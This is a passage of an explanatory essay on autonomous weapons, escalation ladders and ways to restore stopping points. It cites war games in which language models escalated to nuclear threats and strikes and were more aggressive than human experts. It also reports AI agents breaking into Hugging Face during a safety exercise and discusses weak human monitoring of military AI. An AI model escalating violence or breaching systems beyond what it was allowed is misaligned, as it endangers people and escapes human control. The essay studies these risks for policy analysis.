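The models' behaviour also depended on their opponent. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats, and the game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond the mildest form of nuclear signalling. Both games had the same forces and starting point, so the situation alone didn't determine whether the conflict escalated.

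### How the games ended

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, in at most three of Payne's 21 games. GPT-5.2 did so twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe move. Only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a game that included a warning of an imminent attack. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never went further. The models therefore seemed to have a limit, but a much higher one than governments have observed since 1945. They treated the first nuclear strike as an ordinary option and usually held back only from total war.

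Escalation clearly levelled off only in the long game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Of the 21 games, 18 or 19 (Payne's figures differ) ended when one side gained a decisive lead in territory. The rules ended the game at that point, but a real crisis could continue, because a government that had lost the territory might still have nuclear weapons and a reason to use them.

Rivera and colleagues ended their games after 14 days because shorter runs revealed too little and longer ones cost too much. Their main results are averages, which don't show how many individual runs levelled off. The averages stayed well below the maximum score of 180, which a nation would get for launching three nuclear strikes in a day, the most that the instructions allowed. GPT-3.5 averaged 26 at the end of runs that began without an attack.

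We can't predict day 30 from a score that rises over 14 days, because even Richardson's stable arms race grew at first. To find out, researchers would need to run the models for much longer, without a deadline or a winning score, and let both sides agree to stop.

### From models to governments and weapons

Human leaders might behave differently from the models. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Small changes in the scenario's wording also had a large effect on the models. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who works on war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, co-wrote both that study and the one by Rivera and colleagues, which cites her earlier games with people. Those players tended to be more cautious and more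 willing to de-escalate than the language models.

If people are more cautious, the games between models overstate the danger in a crisis that people control. Nuclear war is harder to judge, because nobody can compare the models with leaders who have fought one. Payne suggests that people may hold back out of a fear that models lack. He also considers whether the taboo against nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, and whether no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it.

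The games provide even less evidence about autonomous weapons. A boat in the strait needs software that identifies a nearby vessel and applies a firing rule within seconds. Payne's models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and explained their choice on every turn, producing about 780,000 words in total. Their behaviour in the role of a president is poor evidence of how a boat's software would react to a sharp turn. RAND's game is more relevant, but it was only one game. Payne also stresses that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

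The results matter more for decision-support systems. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer giving a model data on Russian troop movements and asking how to deter an attack. The officer, and then a commander, could reject the suggestions. In the experiments with language models, nobody reviewed the models' choices, and every choice took effect except when there were accidents in Payne's games. These experiments can't show how often people would stop a dangerous recommendation. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who come to rely on a model might approve its suggestions with little thought.

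## Which stopping points survive when machines act, and how could others be restored?

Kahn's ladder rests on five assumptions: leaders choose each step, their rival can see it, there is time before the next one, both sides recognise the same thresholds, and leaders can halt their own forces. These assumptions didn't fully hold even in October 1962, when Soviet officers shot down Major Anderson's plane without asking Moscow. Autonomous systems weaken some of them much more than others, so parts of the ladder still work.

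| Assumption | What autonomy changes | What it leaves alone | What the ladder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders choose each step | People choose some steps in advance, when they write the rules | Ministers choose any step the rules don't cover | Amending: record who, or what, can take each step |
| The rival can see each step | A new firing rule leaves no trace outside the software | Launches and sinkings are as visible as before | Amending: count a change in delegated authority as a step |
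| There is time between steps | Machines close to each other can trade several blows in seconds | Flight times, reloading and cabinet meetings | Replacing on the lowest military rungs |
| Both sides recognise the thresholds | Software observes only the lines that programmers wrote down and sensors can detect | Governments still share thresholds such as nuclear use | Amending: ask whether a machine can detect each threshold |
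| Leaders can halt their own forces | A weapon without a radio link can't receive an order to stop | A weapon with a link may obey more reliably than a frightened crew | Replacing: the ladder assumes control and has no way to show its loss |

The lowest military rungs of Kahn's ladder need the biggest change. When A's boat fired at four seconds and B's boats fired back at ten, Kahn would have drawn two rungs with a decision between them. Nobody had time to make that decision, so the two rungs are one. A government that lets its boats shoot first has already accepted everything the boats can do to each other before a person intervenes. The rungs are separate again higher up, where missiles take minutes to arrive and ministers have to meet.

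Changes in delegated authority are harder to see than movements of ships or bombers. When American bombers went on alert in 1962, their commander sent the order uncoded so that Soviet listeners could pick it up. Players in RAND's war game also tried to show resolve by giving their machines more autonomy, but a real rival couldn't see that change and would have to take the other government's word for it.

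Machines also detect different thresholds than people do. Schelling's limits worked because soldiers and ministers on both sides noticed them. A boat's software can stop at a line of longitude more reliably than most captains, but it may struggle to tell a crewed vessel from an empty one. That is a serious weakness, because loss of life seems to have been the limit that mattered most when Iran shot down the Global Hawk in 2019. Crewed ships could broadcast that people are aboard, much as merchant ships broadcast their identity, but a navy would be tempted to fit the same transmitter to its empty boats.

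### Are these weapons "uniquely destabilising"?

A paper in The Forge, the Australian Defence Force's site for professional military education, argues that automated and autonomous weapons are "uniquely destabilising". Its reasons are that governments take bigger risks when they have no crew to lose (moral hazard), rivals can mistake machine errors for attacks, and decisions happen too fast for restraint.

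The paper supports each reason with real incidents. On 10 February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, then bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange went on until Russia intervened. According to The Forge, Iran would have been highly unlikely to send a crewed plane into such well-defended airspace, and the exchange was a case of uncontrolled escalation.

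That is probably right about Iran's willingness to take the risk. But people ordered every strike, and Israel's wider attack followed the loss of a crewed jet, which fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that crews raise the stakes. The exchange also ended within a day. Infinite escalation would need an outsider to stop it, and Russia's intervention resembles that, but nobody knows whether Israel and Syria would have continued without it.

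The paper's main example of machine error is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The paper says the ship's automated Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, but the US Navy's inquiry mostly blamed human error. Aegis had recorded the plane climbing, while sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. As the paper says, Iran's leaders believed the attack was deliberate. Yet Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think the attack contributed to that decision by convincing Tehran that the United States was joining the war. An error mistaken for a deliberate attack can therefore frighten a government into stopping as well as provoke it.

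These cases fit the opposing view that autonomy only speeds up dynamics Kahn and Schelling already understood. Governments took chances with spy planes, misread accidents and rushed decisions long before they had autonomous weapons. This is a good objection to the claims about moral hazard and error, but a poor one to the claim about speed, because automation doesn't speed up everything equally. In Richardson's model, an arms race that would have levelled off can grow without limit if reactions become faster and restraints don't.

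Running identical software across a fleet is also new. Among the captains of a hundred crewed boats, a few will hesitate at a doubtful order or a strange radar reading. If the boats all run the same program instead, they share its mistakes and may make them at the same moment. The phrase "uniquely destabilising" is therefore too strong for the drones in the paper's examples, but it may prove fair for large fleets that share one set of rules.

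### Limits inside the weapon

A navy can build some stopping points into its own weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to limit how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines already required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed.

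In the strait, A could forbid its boats to fire beyond the middle of the channel and cancel their permission to fire after six hours. It could also require an officer to renew the flotilla's authority once it had sunk two vessels in total. If B adopted the same limits, the two fleets could sink at most four vessels without further approval, whatever the response ratio, and ministers would know this before the boats left port. An expiry time also works on weapons that nobody can reach, such as the submarines in Leys's story that kept hunting after the ceasefire.

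The limit would put A at a military disadvantage if B learned it. B could send two worthless decoys, wait for A's boats to use up their permission to fire, and then attack. A would therefore keep the number secret, but a secret limit can't reassure B. Publishing it would help only a little, because B can't check that A's code follows it. A limit on where the boats may fire is easier to believe, because B can watch them and learn over months that they never shoot past a certain line.

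A default to cease fire would help when an order to stop can't get through. The weapon would need a regular signal to continue and would stop if the signal didn't arrive. Suppose A's 60 drones need this signal every two minutes. In the sixteen-minute clash, they left the shore at 1:10 and would reach a ship 20 km away at 11:10. An officer could stop them as late as 9:00 by sending no more signals. If an explosion had destroyed her headquarters by then, the signals would end and the drones would still stop.

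B's jammers could stop them too, which would remove one of the main attractions of autonomy. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomy set a narrower rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If the link failed, the weapon could still attack targets that an operator had selected, but it couldn't choose new ones.

Self-defence is the hardest part of the rule to write. A boat that holds its fire whenever it loses contact is easy to sink, but one that may defend itself without contact has the same authority that led to the clash over a piece of driftwood. A navy with plenty of cheap boats could order them to retreat and accept the losses, but it would be much less willing to if they were protecting a ship full of sailors.

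Requiring human authorisation for each wider step would let leaders make the decisions Kahn assumed they would make. Software could respond to an attack on its own, but only in the same place and against the same kind of target. An officer would have to approve a move from empty boats to crewed ships, and ministers would have to approve a strike on land. In the strait, the automatic part of the clash would end at 1:10, with three boats sunk and no one dead.

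The delay need not do much harm. B's missiles take four minutes to reach A's coast, so an officer who decided within three minutes could still launch the drones before the missiles landed, even if B fired the moment she was asked. Faster missiles or a narrower strait would remove that margin.

She might also approve the step without really judging it. The Forge cites reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that reviewers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed, although up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. Those reviewers faced thousands of similar decisions. Wider steps should come up much less often, so a navy could send each one to a senior officer who isn't also fighting the battle.

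A government can adopt all these limits without its rival's agreement, and restraint by one side is sometimes enough to make an exchange die out. But limits hidden in software don't help the rival predict what a boat will do in an encounter.

### Rules for meeting at sea and in the air

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on such encounters in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and to signal their intentions. Their officers also met regularly to review complaints. The agreement was easier to sign because it left the rivalry and both fleets intact.

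An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems could extend this approach to uncrewed craft. A and B might set a minimum distance of 500 metres between their boats and choose a light or radio signal to mark boats operating autonomously. They might also agree that a boat facing an obstacle must slow down before it turns. Each navy would have to program its boats to follow these rules. Under these rules, B's boat could have avoided the driftwood without appearing to charge at A's, and A's software would have had more time to check what its sensors had detected.

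This agreement is easier to verify than limits on code, because it covers behaviour that each side can film. A doesn't need to know why B's boat stayed 500 metres away. But navies would lose some of the advantage of drones, since a boat that must keep its distance can't follow a rival closely or block a channel.

The signatories would also have to decide which craft the agreement covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the problem that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Covering every uncrewed craft would avoid most of this disagreement, because B can often see that a boat has no crew but can't see whether software or a distant operator is steering it.

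Such agreements are also vulnerable to politics. China suspended its regular maritime safety talks with the American military in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Officers stopped meeting when an accident between their forces would have been most dangerous. The talks resumed in 2024.

### Somebody to call

Hotlines let people explain what a machine has done. The Forge recommends extending them from political leaders down to the officers who run operations, since a fast clash leaves little time to go through capitals. In the strait, a call could not have prevented the first exchanges. But during the ten minutes the swarm was in the air, A's officer could have told B that the launch was a mistake and the drones were turning back, and B could have confirmed on its radar that they were turning.

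The United States and Russia set up a line of this kind in Syria in 2015. In February 2018, American officers used it before and during an attack by Syrian forces and Russian mercenaries on a base with American troops. The Russian officers said the attackers weren't theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers, and Moscow didn't retaliate. The line let the Americans explain themselves, and it probably helped keep the two armies from fighting each other, but the officers at the other end didn't or wouldn't stop the attack, and they couldn't stop a swarm that had no radio.

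A hotline also needs somebody willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

The newest arrangement of this kind concerns AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence". On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

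The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed somewhat about what would trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the channel to cover AI agents that break into computers in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

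Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other. The channel would be useful if a runaway program crossed a border and its owners wanted to tell the other side it was out of control before that side retaliated. It is unclear whether either military would use the channel after a clash between drones.

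### Keeping nuclear forces out of it

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and command networks for ways that an error, an intruder or a false alarm could lead to a launch. The United States did one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in a December 2021 law. A review in B might identify the computers that its nuclear and conventional forces share and the missile brigade's instructions to launch if it loses contact, both of which B could correct without consulting A.

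Separate networks cost money, and some generals would regard the brigade's instructions as a useful deterrent. The reviewers can also test only for failures they have imagined. Verification is even harder, because a list of weaknesses in a nuclear command system would be extremely valuable to an enemy. B would therefore keep the findings secret, and A could not know that B's forces had become less likely to fire by mistake.

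Governments can at least promise to keep people in charge. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that kept this promise couldn't make the fully automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested on British MPs. It could still build something like Perimeter, which in most accounts left the final decision to an officer in a bunker. The statement doesn't cover the software that warns leaders of an attack, or conventional drones that follow missile submarines. Neither country can check whether the other is complying, and Russia took no part.

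In June 2026 the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred federal agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. American nuclear policy may not have changed, since the memorandum requires adherence to the chain of command and provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. But a rival judging whether Washington still accepts the Lima statement has one less public document to rely on.

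### What American policy allows

The same memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the January 2023 version requires human judgment over the use of force, but not a human in the loop. Somebody must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. If A's navy followed this policy, an officer could satisfy the requirement by sending the boats out in the morning, even if the boats started a battle at noon.

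The 2023 directive contains some of the limits described above. Under it, a weapon should complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. But Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". A spokesperson told the site in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

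Another Pentagon document points towards more delegation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine's chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

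Human monitoring is a stopping point only if someone is watching and can intervene. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

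The Pentagon is also in a hurry to field uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for uncrewed forces should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the headquarters' mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. That makes the choice of firing rules more urgent, because each rule will apply to many more weapons.

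Companies are unlikely to supply the missing limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after it refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons. Trump's memorandum goes further and prohibits any company from having the ability to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off their software during a battle, but it means that the government has to control any off switch.

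### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty might restrain a rival's weapons, which American rules can't do. The natural place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether the text should be binding.

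The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, says around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked it. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters the result could combine binding and non-binding parts.

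Even a binding text might do little about escalation, because the campaign for it is mainly meant to protect people from the weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. A ban on targeting people would still allow A's boats to sink B's uncrewed ones.

The Red Cross also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which addresses the problem more directly. But A's boat may behave predictably in every test and still end up in an unpredictable exchange when it meets B's. The Red Cross's proposed limits on time, area and scale would do more to contain a clash, since they apply regardless of what the other side's software does.

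If the experts fail, supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out of both. If they also refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind several of the states whose machines are most likely to meet in a crisis.
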